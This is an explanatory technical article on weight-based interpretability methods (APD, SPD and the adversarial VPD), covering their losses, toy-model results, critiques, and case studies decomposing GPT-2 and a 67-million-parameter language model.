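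The original network stays fixed throughout. APD treats its biases as one extra component that is always on.

### What APD recovered

On the network with five features in two dimensions, and on a larger one with 40 features in ten, APD found components that point in almost exactly the right directions but are 7–11% too short. The simplicity penalty probably causes this, because it shrinks singular values much as an SAE's sparsity penalty shrinks its latents. Training was also brittle on the smaller network, and worked only when the attributions came from the decomposed network, a change that did not help elsewhere.

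The next, harder test used the compressed computation model, in which 100 inputs, each nonzero 1% of the time, enter a 1,000-dimensional residual stream through fixed random directions. A single MLP with 50 neurons helps produce $y_i=x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for every input, so there are twice as many functions as neurons. APD started with 130 components, to allow for some going unused, and learned one for each of the 100 functions. Each of these components used roughly the same neurons that the original network uses for that function.

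Braun and colleagues then removed half the components at random. The error usually stayed small when they kept the components responsible for the active inputs, but rose sharply when they removed those too. However, the errors fell into two clusters because some components also implemented part of a second function.

A third model spreads the 50 neurons over two layers. APD still found components that span both layers, which an SAE trained on one layer can't do, but more of them combined two functions. In a fourth model, the researchers set the weights by hand so that separate groups of ten neurons approximate four trigonometric curves. APD separated the groups only approximately, and small changes in the training settings changed its results substantially. The researchers say they cherry-picked the published result from many runs.

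Much of the trouble comes from $k$, the average number of components selected per input. In the compressed computation model, 100 inputs contain 100 active features on average, but the number varies. With $k=1$, some batches therefore have more active features than selected components, and packing two functions into one component lowers the training loss. The team used $k=1.28$ to avoid this, which selects 128 components for an average of 100 active features. With this surplus, APD spread some functions over several components. Forcing every component to have rank one in each layer largely fixed both problems, and the next method adopted that restriction.

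### Random masks instead of attributions

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of this procedure. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one subcomponents:

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^{\top}$$

The number of subcomponents can exceed the rank of $W$, as with the five columns of the rank-two matrix above. Subcomponents also take much less memory than full APD components. In the compressed computation model, a full APD component has a value for each of the 100,000 MLP weights, while a subcomponent of one matrix takes only 1,050 numbers to store.

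Each subcomponent has a causal importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1, which says how far the network can do without it on input $x$. At 0.95, removing up to 5% of the subcomponent should leave the output unchanged. A very small neural network predicts this value from $v_c\cdot a$, the amount of the activation $a$ that the subcomponent reads. SPD then draws a random number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 and scales the subcomponent by the ablation mask

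$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c$$

An important subcomponent, with $g_c=1$, always stays whole. An unimportant one, with $g_c=0$, gets a random scale anywhere from 0 to 1. Writing $W'(x,r)=\sum_c m_c u_c v_c^{\top}$ for the masked weights, the loss is

$$L=L_{\text{faith}}+\beta_1 D\big(f(x\,|\,W'),f(x\,|\,W)\big)+\beta_2 L_{\text{layerwise}}+\beta_3\sum_c g_c(x)^p$$

The layerwise term repeats the output comparison with masks in only one layer at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term pushes every importance towards zero. If the masks then damage something the output depends on, the comparison terms push the importance back up. One random draw per training step was enough.

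In the five-feature network, take the column decomposition and let feature 3 be active with value 1. The correct importances are $g=(0,0,1,0,0)$. Suppose the random draw is $r=(0.2,\,0.9,\,0.4,\,0.7,\,0.1)$. The masks are then

$$m=(0.2,\;0.9,\;1,\;0.7,\;0.1)$$

The third draw has no effect because $g_3=1$. The masked matrix replaces $W$ in both places, and the five values before the ReLU are

$$(-0.68,\;-0.04,\;1,\;-0.13,\;-0.56)$$

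The output is still $(0,0,1,0,0)$. Every other draw gives the same output, since no mask between 0 and 1 can raise the other four values above zero. If the importance network had predicted $g_3=0.6$, the third mask could fall to 0.6, and the third output would be $0.36\times1.447-0.447\approx0.07$ instead of 1, so training would increase $g_3$.

The same example shows that gradients can misjudge the effect of removing a component. Scaling the third component by $m$ gives an output of $1.447m^2-0.447$, which has a slope of 2.89 at $m=1$. The gradient therefore predicts a drop of 2.89 if the component is removed, but the true drop is 1. The components are still ranked correctly here, but they may not be in networks with flatter nonlinearities, and then APD trains the wrong components.

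| Problem in APD | Change in SPD |
|---|---|
| A component can be as large as the whole network | Subcomponents have rank one and stay in one matrix |
| Someone must guess $k$, the number of components per input | The importance networks learn it, given a penalty strength $\beta_3$ |
| Gradients misjudge the effect of removal | Training removes subcomponents by random amounts and compares outputs |
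| The simplicity penalty shrinks components | The penalty falls on importances and leaves the weights alone |
| Unselected components receive no correction | Almost every subcomponent receives gradients on every input |

Because the method works in single matrices, it splits a mechanism that spans several directions or layers into subcomponents that someone has to group afterwards. Grouping was easy in the toy models, where subcomponents that belong together are visibly active together, but Bushnaq and colleagues had no general procedure for it.

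Random masks also test some removals far more often than others. If ten subcomponents are unimportant, the chance that one draw gives all ten mask values below 0.1 is one in ten billion, so later work chooses some masks adversarially.

### SPD on the shared toy models

The learned pieces are compared with the true columns of $W$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the directions match, and by the ratio of their lengths, which is 1 if there is no shrinkage. The last two rows come from a new variant that inserts an identity matrix between the two uses of $W$.

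| Network | APD: cosine | APD: length ratio | SPD: cosine | SPD: length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with identity | failed | – | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with identity | failed | – | 1.000 | 1.031 |

A sparse replacement for a linear layer can always lower its loss by adding narrower latents, which leads to feature splitting. Braun and colleagues had argued that the number of weight components can't keep growing this way, because the components must add up to the original matrix. The two-dimensional identity matrix tests this claim. SPD had 20 subcomponents available and used two, leaving the others close to zero. Together the two form a single block that is active on almost every input.

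In the compressed computation model, SPD split the MLP's input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per function, and matched the original network's use of its neurons more closely than APD had. It treated the output matrix as one block of rank 50. In a two-layer version, it found the same pattern, with the block spanning both layers. SPD also decomposed a three-layer version with 102 functions and 51 neurons, which APD could not do. Results in the deeper models varied with the random seed. In the two-layer model, the subcomponents relied on the neurons slightly more than the original network did, and the team could not identify why.

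The penalty strength $\beta_3$ still needs careful tuning. If it is too low, one feature activates many subcomponents of the input matrix. If it is too high, the importances drop well below 1, the output errors grow, and the output matrix splits into about one piece per function.

### How much the toy evidence proves

The output matrix shows that this model is a weak check on SPD, because its true mechanisms became known only by applying SPD. APD had found about 100 components in that matrix, which its developers took to be correct. Bushnaq and colleagues say they were unsure beforehand which answer was right, and concluded from SPD's result that it was a single block. They have decent reasons: SPD's components don't carry parts of a second function, its output errors rise when $\beta_3$ forces the finer split, and the block agrees with their theory of how such networks should work.

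The compressed computation model has a deeper problem, as Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025). One of them had helped to create the model. It was supposed to show a network computing more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The 100 random input directions overlap slightly, however, so the residual stream delivers each $x_i$ mixed with a little of the others. If $E$ is the matrix of those directions, the MLP really has to supply

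$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+(I-E^{\top}E)\,x$$

The mixing term, on the right, is an unintended result of the design. Bhagat and colleagues separated the two terms and compared the network with a simple solution that computes 50 of the functions and ignores the rest. They found that the network's advantage over this solution grows with the size of the mixing term and vanishes without it. The network seems to do well by correcting the mixture rather than by fitting 100 ReLU functions into 50 neurons.

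The APD paper had already warned that its toy model might differ from true computation in superposition, and one of SPD's authors later conceded that the model was a worse test than they had hoped. The criticism removes most of the evidence that the methods can separate many computations that share the same neurons, though it doesn't make the decompositions wrong, since a method should describe whatever a network does. Later experiments suggest that a different training loss produces a network that does compute in superposition, which would be a better test.

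Another objection, from a critic in an online discussion of SPD, was that the 100 input directions are linearly independent, so one can write any input matrix's effect on them as 100 rank-one pieces, each responding to one input. The reply was that the functions still interfere once they reach the 50 neurons. That is true, but the critic's point holds for the input matrix and for the five columns of $W$ above. Even a matrix of random numbers has one column per feature. SPD found a piece for each feature where the features are linearly independent, and a single block where they are not, as in the identity matrix (five features in two dimensions) and the output matrix (100 functions through 50 neurons).

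These results are good evidence that SPD finds a sparse split when one exists, but weaker evidence that the split reflects something the network learned. A control with random weights, like the one Heap and colleagues ran on SAEs, would help to test whether it does. The argument also narrows the claim about feature splitting. If a linear layer receives sparse, linearly independent inputs, SPD should divide it by input, because this lowers the number of pieces in use. The pieces must add up to the layer's weights, which limits how far SPD can divide it, but the inputs still influence where the divisions fall.

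The same critic worried that SPD would reveal little about MLP output matrices in real transformers, because these write to the residual stream with no nonlinearity directly after them. The SPD author replied that writing out each computation separately would be a very noisy design, so a network probably uses the output matrix as one global map, and a good method should show this. The two did not agree, and results from toy models can't establish what large networks do.

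### First steps beyond toy models

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, took a different route in April 2025, between APD and SPD. For each input, their method computes the gradient of a divergence between the network's output and some baseline output, with respect to all the weights. It then looks for a small set of directions $V_k$ in parameter space that rebuild these gradients, with only a few in use per input:

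$$\nabla_{\theta}D\big(f(x\,|\,\theta),\,f_{\text{base}}\big)\approx\sum_k a_k(x)\,V_k$$

The baseline has to differ from the network's own output, because the divergence between identical outputs has zero slope. The directions can have a rank above one, so researchers can skip some of the grouping that SPD requires. But the directions don't have to add up to the weights, so the method isn't parameter-faithful. It is also local, because a gradient describes only small changes, and it can be misleading about the effect of removing a whole component. In the five-feature example, the slope was almost three times the true effect of removal.

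Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to transformers. They needed a new importance function because the same word can matter at one position and not at another. In "sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" matters more for what follows "manager", but a predictor that processes one token at a time may not distinguish the two. They therefore added a small attention layer to give the predictor information from the other tokens. They also added a loss with every mask set exactly to its importance, so that training always tests removing everything unimportant at once.

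The first toy model was a two-layer attention-only transformer trained to continue a repeated pattern. A special token $s$ appears once at a random place in a sequence and again at the end, and the model has to predict the token $m$ that followed the first $s$. In the known solution, $m$ attends to the $s$ before it in the first layer and stores the information that it follows $s$. In the second layer, the final $s$ attends to $m$ and copies its identity.

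SPD recovered this circuit. The query, key and value matrices of the first layer each needed one subcomponent, as did the query and key matrices of the second, and nearly all were active at the expected positions. The second layer's value matrix used 11, with about five active at a time, presumably because one direction can't distinguish 128 possible tokens. With only the important subcomponents kept, the output diverged from the original by about 0.0001. The first layer's attention pattern differed much more, by 0.385, so the decomposed model matched the output without matching every intermediate step. This may be harmless, since a position with no active query or key subcomponents spreads its attention evenly, and most positions don't affect the answer.

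Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2 small on just two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Most subcomponents aren't needed for so little text, so SPD can use the spare ones to build a new shortcut, for example by writing "golf" directly into the last layer, and then mark everything else as unimportant. The subcomponents would still add up to GPT-2's weights. To prevent this, the researchers inserted the masked weights into random subsets of layers and left GPT-2's own weights in the others. A shortcut then fails whenever its layer keeps the original weights, and it may not work with the original weights in other layers.

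The result had 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP layer were active only on "obe" and "Bryant", and one only on "Woods". Removing these directions from GPT-2 made the correct sport much less likely but had little effect on 100 other factual sentences. The association was also one-way. With the golf direction removed, GPT-2 still named Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

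This is good evidence that GPT-2 uses those directions for those facts, but it is less certain that it stores the facts there. Christensen and Smith show that GPT-2 can predict basketball with an entire layer deleted, even the layer where editing the fact works best, so a successful intervention doesn't establish where a fact is stored. They can't run the same check on the first layer, because deleting it breaks the model. The figure of 96 also covers only two sentences, not everything GPT-2 does, because training didn't require separating the subcomponents that handle other text.

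By September 2026, researchers had moved to much larger corpora. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) uses 2 billion tokens to decompose weights in GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, with an average of 32 components in use. The importance function has also grown, from a network with 16 hidden neurons in most of the SPD toy models to a transformer with four or five blocks. In an SAE, an encoder this powerful might compute features the model doesn't have. Bushnaq and colleagues are less concerned about this in SPD, because the function only predicts which parts can be removed, and training checks those predictions by removing them.

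## Decomposing the weights of a 67-million-parameter language model

SPD worked mainly on toy models, and its test on GPT-2 small used two sentences. In April 2026, researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and several collaborators decomposed every layer of a small language model. The team included Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, who had developed SPD. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's rank-one subcomponents and causal importances but also searches for the ablation masks that do the most damage. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* describes the method and its results.

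The team trained the model on part of the Pile. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, more than half of them in the matrix that converts tokens to vectors and back, which VPD did not decompose. Each layer has six weight matrices, four in attention (query, key, value and output) and two in the MLP. The team split these 24 matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, using about 13 billion tokens from the model's training data.

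### Five losses

VPD writes each weight matrix as

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

The Δ-component is the part of the original weights that the subcomponents don't cover, so Δ and the subcomponents always add up to those weights. VPD fixes Δ's causal importance at 0 on every input, so the model has to work with Δ partly or fully removed. Otherwise, Δ could contain the whole model and leave nothing for the subcomponents to explain.

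A single transformer with eight blocks predicts the importance $g_c$ of every subcomponent at every token. It takes the inputs to all 24 matrices and can use later tokens as well as earlier ones. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model being decomposed.

The ablation masks have the same form as in SPD, $m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)r_c$, but VPD does not always choose $r_c$ at random. The training loss is a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, $S_c$ is the sum of $g_c^p$ over the $N$ tokens of a batch.

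| Loss | What it measures | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original output under random masks | Removing unimportant subcomponents does little harm on average |
| Adversarial reconstruction | The same divergence under the most damaging masks that a search finds | Removing them does little harm even in bad cases |
| Importance minimality | $\frac1N\sum_c S_c$ | Few subcomponents matter on any one token |
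| Frequency minimality | $\frac1N\sum_c S_c\log_2(1+S_c)$ | A subcomponent doesn't combine unrelated jobs |
| Δ penalty | Mean squared entry of Δ | The subcomponents nearly add up to the weights without Δ |

The exponent $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty at the start and about 0.4 at the end, while an importance of 1 adds 1 throughout. The penalty is therefore easy to optimise early on and later comes closer to counting the subcomponents in use.

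The frequency loss is new. The team had noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when the activation's dot product with $v_c$ was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Importance minimality does not favor separating such jobs. Suppose each occurs on 1,000 tokens of a batch, never together. The total is 2,000 important uses whether one subcomponent does both jobs or two subcomponents do one each. The frequency loss, before dividing by $N$, is $2{,}000\times\log_2 2{,}001\approx21{,}900$ for the combined subcomponent and $2\times1{,}000\times\log_2 1{,}001\approx19{,}900$ for the separate ones. Halving how often a subcomponent is important lowers the loss by about one unit per use.

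The team justifies the logarithm with an argument about description length, in which weights that matter more often must be stored more precisely. They also say they settled on this form largely by trial and error.

A loss that rewards narrower subcomponents could also split a mechanism that really is one thing. The reconstruction losses have to prevent this.

### A lookup table that satisfies the weaker requirements

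Mechanistic faithfulness also has to exclude a more extreme case than the unrelated expert networks described in the APD paper. In this case, each training input $x$ has its own component $\theta_x$, which reproduces the model's output on $x$ by itself and has importance 1 on $x$ and 0 on every other input. One last component equals the original weights minus the sum of all the others and has importance 0 everywhere.

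This decomposition is parameter-faithful and needs only one component per input, but it is a lookup table of the training text. One can build it without looking inside the model, and it doesn't explain how the model handles inputs outside the table.

The smallest possible case is a network with one weight, 2, that doubles its input. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 5 and 7. The lookup table has three components equal to 2, one for each input, and a remainder of −4. On input 5, the component for 5 gives the right answer, 10, if the other two components and the remainder are all absent.

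If removal has to work in any combination, the other three components can also be partly or fully present. The components for 1 and 7 together contribute between 0 and 4, and the remainder contributes between −4 and 0. The total weight can therefore be anywhere from −2 to 6, and the output anywhere from −10 to 30. The lookup table fails, while a single component of 2 that is important on all three inputs passes.

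Random masks would usually catch this as well. They give the right weight on average, but with a standard deviation of about 1.4.

The requirement also makes it possible to combine explanations. If a set of components $S_1$ explains the output on $x_1$ and a set $S_2$ explains it on $x_2$, their union should work on both:

$$f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1\cup S_2}\theta_i\Big)\approx f\Big(x_1\,\Big|\sum_{i\in S_1}\theta_i\Big)$$

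and likewise for $x_2$. The lookup table's components for 5 and 7 together give a weight of 4, which is wrong for both inputs. A researcher could not build an account of the model from such pieces by studying one sentence after another.

A critic objected that in SPD's toy models, each linearly independent input can have its own piece. This objection applies only partly here. Real text produces far more distinct activations than the model's 768 dimensions, so VPD cannot build a complete lookup table with one piece per input. But it could still divide a matrix by groups of inputs that lie in separate directions.

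### Why random masks were not enough

With many unimportant subcomponents, SPD's random masks give a misleadingly good result because their effects mostly cancel.

Suppose 1,000 subcomponents are judged unimportant on some input. Half each raise one token's logit by 0.02, and the other half each lower it by 0.02. A random mask typically changes the logit by only about 0.18. A mask that keeps the first half and removes the second raises it by 10, which multiplies the odds of that token by about 22,000. The typical effect of a random mask grows with the square root of the number of subcomponents, while the worst-case effect grows linearly.

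The team found this weakness in a decomposition they trained without the adversarial loss but otherwise with the same settings as their main one. An adversarial search could find masks for such decompositions that made the predictions worse than random guessing. Adding the adversarial loss helped most when $r_c$ was small, which means the test removed nearly all of every unimportant subcomponent. Random draws almost never test this case.

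VPD finds damaging masks by gradient ascent. It starts with initial values of $r$, computes how the output's KL divergence changes with each one, and moves them all in the direction that increases the divergence. Any value that falls below 0 is set to 0, and any value that rises above 1 is set to 1. VPD then trains the subcomponents and the importance network to reduce the divergence under the resulting masks. If a subcomponent rated unimportant causes damage, training can raise its importance or change it so that it no longer interferes.

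A full search on every batch would take too long, so during training VPD keeps the values of $r$ from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch. The search gradually accumulates damaging masks. However, it could get stuck during training and stop finding the worst masks, so the team evaluates the decomposition with longer searches that start from scratch.

### Why complete robustness would be too strict

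The example with 1,000 subcomponents could also describe a correct decomposition. In theoretical models of computation in superposition, the circuits that a layer is not using still add a little interference. These contributions are unrelated to each other, so they roughly cancel and the model works. An unrestricted search could remove only the circuits whose interference is negative. The output would then change a great deal, even though it seems right to call all of these circuits unused.

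The VPD team therefore wants to penalise masks that do damage on many inputs and tolerate masks that exploit the noise on just one. In evaluation, the search must keep each subcomponent's $r_c$ the same for every passage in the batch. In training, the values of $r$ persist while the text changes, which also makes them hard to fit to a single passage.

The paper gives the example of removing a model's knowledge of biology. Someone would subtract the subcomponents that matter only in biology texts and expect the model to behave normally on other texts. The choice of subcomponents is unlikely to match the exact pattern of noise in some unrelated sentence. But if the decomposition has a systematic defect, the edit could damage the model's behavior on many texts that have nothing to do with biology.

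Nobody yet knows how much robustness is enough. The team suggests asking which combinations of subcomponents people will want to remove, and on which inputs. That standard is sensible for editing a model but less satisfactory for testing whether the subcomponents are the model's mechanisms, because the answer depends on what the researcher plans to do with them. The team partly accepts this point, saying that inactive circuits are somewhat involved in the output and that leaving them out is a good approximation.

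The test may also be stricter than necessary because VPD groups subcomponents only after training. Until then, the search can remove just one of two rank-one subcomponents that belong to the same larger mechanism, which may do harm that removing both would not.

### How well the parts reproduce the model

After training, 9,972 of the 38,912 subcomponents were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. On an average token, 205 had an importance above zero. That is 2.1% of the live subcomponents, or between eight and nine per matrix, while each matrix can have a rank of up to 768. Layer 1 (counting from zero) has 848 live subcomponents, compared with 3,709 in layer 0 and 3,472 in layer 3. The team suspects that something went wrong in layer 1, partly because the subcomponents of its MLP seem to interact with each other unusually often.

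They measured prediction quality in several ways, always leaving out the Δ-component. The last column, pretraining compute recovered, compares each result with the original model at earlier points in its training. A value of 10% means that the decomposed model predicts text as well as the original did after a tenth of its training.

| Subcomponents in use | CE loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
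|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| All, scaled by their importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The second row shows that the subcomponents nearly add up to the original weights. Keeping only the roughly 205 subcomponents with nonzero importance raises the loss by 0.23, which means the probability of the correct next token falls by about 20% (geometric mean). This is a good result for replacing all 24 matrices at once, but it is far from an exact reproduction.

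The percentages in the last column exaggerate small differences in loss, because a model improves slowly late in training. A rise of 0.01 in the loss lowers the percentage by 18 points. The team compares its 8–27% with the 10% that an earlier study reported for an SAE with 16 million latents in a single layer of GPT-4. They note that this assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The two models also differ greatly in size, so the comparison is weak evidence about which method is better.

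Random masks do better than keeping only the important subcomponents because they leave, on average, half of each unimportant one in place. VPD also never trains on the case where every unimportant subcomponent is absent and every important one is whole. Christensen and Smith had added a similar case to SPD's loss, with each mask equal to its importance. The VPD team left it out because they found that training on it makes almost perfect reconstruction easy without capturing more of the model's computation, since the subcomponents can learn to work only under that mask. The figures from 2.94 to 3.02 are therefore more informative than lower ones obtained by training on the case being tested.

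The adversarial results are weaker. The team ran new searches of different lengths on 128 passages of 512 tokens each.

| Steps in the search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

At a divergence of 0.83, the decomposed model gives the tokens that the original would choose a bit less than half their original probability, in the geometric mean. The text it generates under such masks still makes some sense. At 40.22, its predictions are useless. Even a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8, so the masked model must be confidently wrong.

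The failure at 320 steps shows that some combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents can together destroy the model's output on a whole batch. This does not refute the decomposition, since complete robustness is not the goal, but the team says the decomposition is less robust than they would like. They believe a better search during training could make it considerably more robust, for instance by concentrating on subcomponents that are important for other passages in the same batch.

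Like an end-to-end SAE, a VPD decomposition could in principle match the model's output by computing it in a different way. One result is evidence against this happening on a large scale. VPD's error on the model's hidden activations was 0.41, fairly close to the 0.33 reached by a second decomposition that the team trained with an added loss for matching those activations. The team doesn't want a perfect match, because the activations contain some interference that the output does not depend on.

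Decompositions trained with different random seeds agree only partly. The team trained five and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the write directions $u_c$ and 0.52 for the read directions $v_c$, compared with about 0.13 before training. For the complete rank-one matrices it was 0.28, compared with 0.01. The runs clearly have something in common, but many individual subcomponents differ. The team suggests that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, the subcomponents from one run are one valid way of dividing the weights and may not be the units the model itself uses.

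### Attention that spans several heads

An attention layer usually has several heads that run in parallel, each computing how much to draw on each earlier position. This model has six per layer. A single operation can be spread over several heads, though researchers often study one head at a time. VPD decomposes the query and key matrices of all heads together, so a subcomponent can span multiple heads.

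The score that determines how strongly a head attends from one position to another is a product of a query and a key. If $a$ is the activation at the current position and $a'$ the activation at the earlier one, the score in head $h$ splits into contributions from pairs of subcomponents:

$$\text{score}_h=\sum_{c,c'}(v_c\cdot a)\,\big(u_c^{h}\cdot R\,u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(v_{c'}\cdot a')$$

Here $c$ runs over query subcomponents and $c'$ over key subcomponents. The matrix $R$ is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions. A pair adds much to the score only if both subcomponents respond to their activations and their write directions align after the rotation for that distance.

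In layer 1, one such pair accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens. Its query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and its key subcomponent on 99.8%. They interact most strongly at short distances, in several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had strongly attended to them. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer did not noticeably reduce that attention. This is good evidence that one operation runs across several heads and that VPD has isolated the part of the query matrix responsible for it.

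Another query subcomponent shows why the method needs causal importance as well as activation. It responds strongly to most forms of "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but is usually causally important only after words like "it" or "there", as in "there is a problem". After "she", it still responds but has little effect on attention because there is no matching key. The matching keys come from two subcomponents, one for "it" and another mainly for "there" and "here". The detector is crude, since it sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. The team reached this interpretation by reading examples and comparing interaction strengths, and did not trace what later layers do with the result.

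### Removing subcomponents from the model

A subcomponent is part of a weight matrix, so researchers can test its role by subtracting it from the original model. The VPD team did this in two case studies. Even a short prompt can involve hundreds of subcomponents, so they needed to know which ones to examine.

To narrow them down, they kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances for a single prompt and a single predicted token. They did this in two ways. In the first, the model had to keep predicting the token under random and adversarial masks. In the second, it only had to predict the token when the masks equalled the importances, which resembles how many earlier methods find circuits.

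On "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The table shows the probability of "her" under different masks for the two sets of subcomponents.

| Masks used for selection | Subcomponents kept | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Importances alone | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

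The six subcomponents look like a complete explanation. Four carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also predict "her" in "The lady lost her crown". Removing just the one in the output matrix of the last attention layer from the original model changes the model's top prediction to "his".

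But the six predict "her" with more confidence than the model does, and they fail completely when the search sets how much of the other subcomponents to restore. They are enough to produce the answer, but they leave out the subcomponents that suppress competing answers. Selecting with only random masks kept 14 subcomponents, which failed in the same way. The team concludes that earlier methods that look for small circuits without adversarial masks probably also underestimated how much of the network is involved.

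That conclusion is plausible, but each of these tests uses a single prompt, so the search can fit its masks to the noise on that passage, which it can't do in training. The team reduces this problem by letting the search control only subcomponents that were important somewhere on the original prompt. Some of the 150 could still be there to guard against unlikely combinations of masks.

The bracket study is a better check because it compares the masks with the original model's behavior. On the prompt "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The adversarial selection kept 158 subcomponents. Two of them, in the output matrices of the MLPs in layers 2 and 3, contribute most directly to the prediction.

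| Removed from the original model | Probability of the closing angle bracket |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| The MLP subcomponent in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| The MLP subcomponent in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| Both MLP subcomponents | 0.046 |
| The selected attention outputs in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| The selected attention outputs in layer 2 | 0.02 |

When both MLP subcomponents are removed, the model moves much of the probability to other closing symbols, such as a round bracket. It still seems to represent that something is open, but no longer which kind. The attention outputs in layer 2 have a similar role. Without them, the probability of a closing round bracket rises from 0.079 to 0.279 and that of a square one from 0.015 to 0.075.

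Information about the opening bracket reaches the last token partly through a two-stage process. Layer 1 carries some of it forward by attending to recent tokens and punctuation. This helps activate a query in layer 2 that attends to opening brackets and similar symbols. The MLPs then raise the probability of the closing bracket.

The removal in layer 1 also tests the two kinds of masks. In the original model, it cut the probability from 0.547 to 0.015. The researchers then made the same removal within the set of 158 subcomponents. The probability fell to 0.021 with adversarial masks, but with the importances as masks it stayed at about 1.000, as if layer 1 didn't matter. This is the most direct evidence in the two studies that the adversarial test gives a better account of the model, although it comes from only one prompt.

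These experiments show that the selected weights matter for the predictions. They do not show that this decomposition works better than another one of the same matrices, because the team did not remove comparable pieces from a different decomposition. Still, a purely arbitrary division is unlikely, because removing two of the nearly 10,000 rank-one pieces had a large and specific effect.

### Editing one subcomponent by hand

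If a subcomponent has a known role, changing it should change the model's behaviour predictably. The team tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after the ":". Most colons are not part of emoticons, so a rule that applied to every colon token would damage ordinary text.

They found six subcomponents in the output matrix of layer 2's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and very little to the same character elsewhere. They picked one and kept its read direction $v$, which detects the emoticon. They replaced its write direction $u$ with one that raises the logit of "o":

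$$W'=W-\Big(u+\alpha\,\frac{w_o}{\lVert w_o\rVert}\Big)v^{\top}$$

Here $w_o$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The edit needs a minus sign because this subcomponent's dot product $v\cdot a$ is negative at the start of an emoticon. If the dot product is −5 and $\alpha$ is 3, the edit adds a vector of length 15 in the direction of $w_o$.

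For comparison, the team trained low-rank adapters on the same matrix, using 10 or 947 examples. Each example contained the start of an emoticon and the 20 tokens on either side. Training rewarded the adapter for predicting "o" and penalised changes to its predictions on the surrounding tokens. The team then compared how much each method changed predictions elsewhere at the same probability of "o".

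| Side effects measured on | Adapters with 10 examples | Adapters with 947 examples |
|---|---|---|
| The 20 tokens on either side | Better than the manual edit | Better than the manual edit |
| Other text from the whole dataset | Worse than the manual edit | Better than the manual edit |

Ordinary training was thus more precise when it had enough examples. The manual edit did better only when training used very few examples, and then only in the wider text, because training an adapter on ten short passages does nothing to preserve the model's behavior there. The team tried only this one simple edit. They note that the new direction also passes through another layer before the output, where it may cause some of the side effects.

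The researchers openly describe the example as cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because a few subcomponents seemed to deal with nothing else, so the result doesn't show how often such an edit would work. They also counted an emoticon only if the chosen subcomponent responded to it, and they drew the adapters' training examples from the same selection. If the subcomponent misses some emoticons, neither the edit's score nor the adapters' scores would reveal it. The experiment supports the narrower claim that this piece of the matrix detects a particular context and that changing what it writes has roughly the expected effect.

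*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, extended the idea to training by fine-tuning selected subcomponents of the same decomposition. Results improved after it restricted training to a single subcomponent that dealt exclusively with German. The project describes this as an exploratory case study and a sanity check on the decomposition. It modestly supports the view that the subcomponents are useful for modifying the model. Because it reuses the published decomposition, it does not test whether VPD would work as well on another model or when applied by another group.

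### What the graphs leave out

The team draws its case studies as attribution graphs, in which each node is a subcomponent and each arrow shows how strongly one influences another. If $a_c=v_c\cdot a$ is the amount of the activation that subcomponent $c$ reads, the arrow from $c'$ to $c$ has the value

$$\mathrm{attr}(c'\to c)=\Big(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\Big)^{\!*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

The star means the derivative excludes influence that passes through other subcomponents. The arrow therefore measures only the direct effect, which can skip several layers by passing through the residual stream.

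The team stresses that such a graph is not the model's computation. Nobody could use it to calculate the output without also running the model. Each arrow reduces a possibly complicated nonlinear relationship to one number that holds for one prompt. That number can also be misleading. If a head already puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change in the score has almost no effect, so the derivative is close to zero, even though removing the subcomponent that produced the score could redirect the head's attention entirely.

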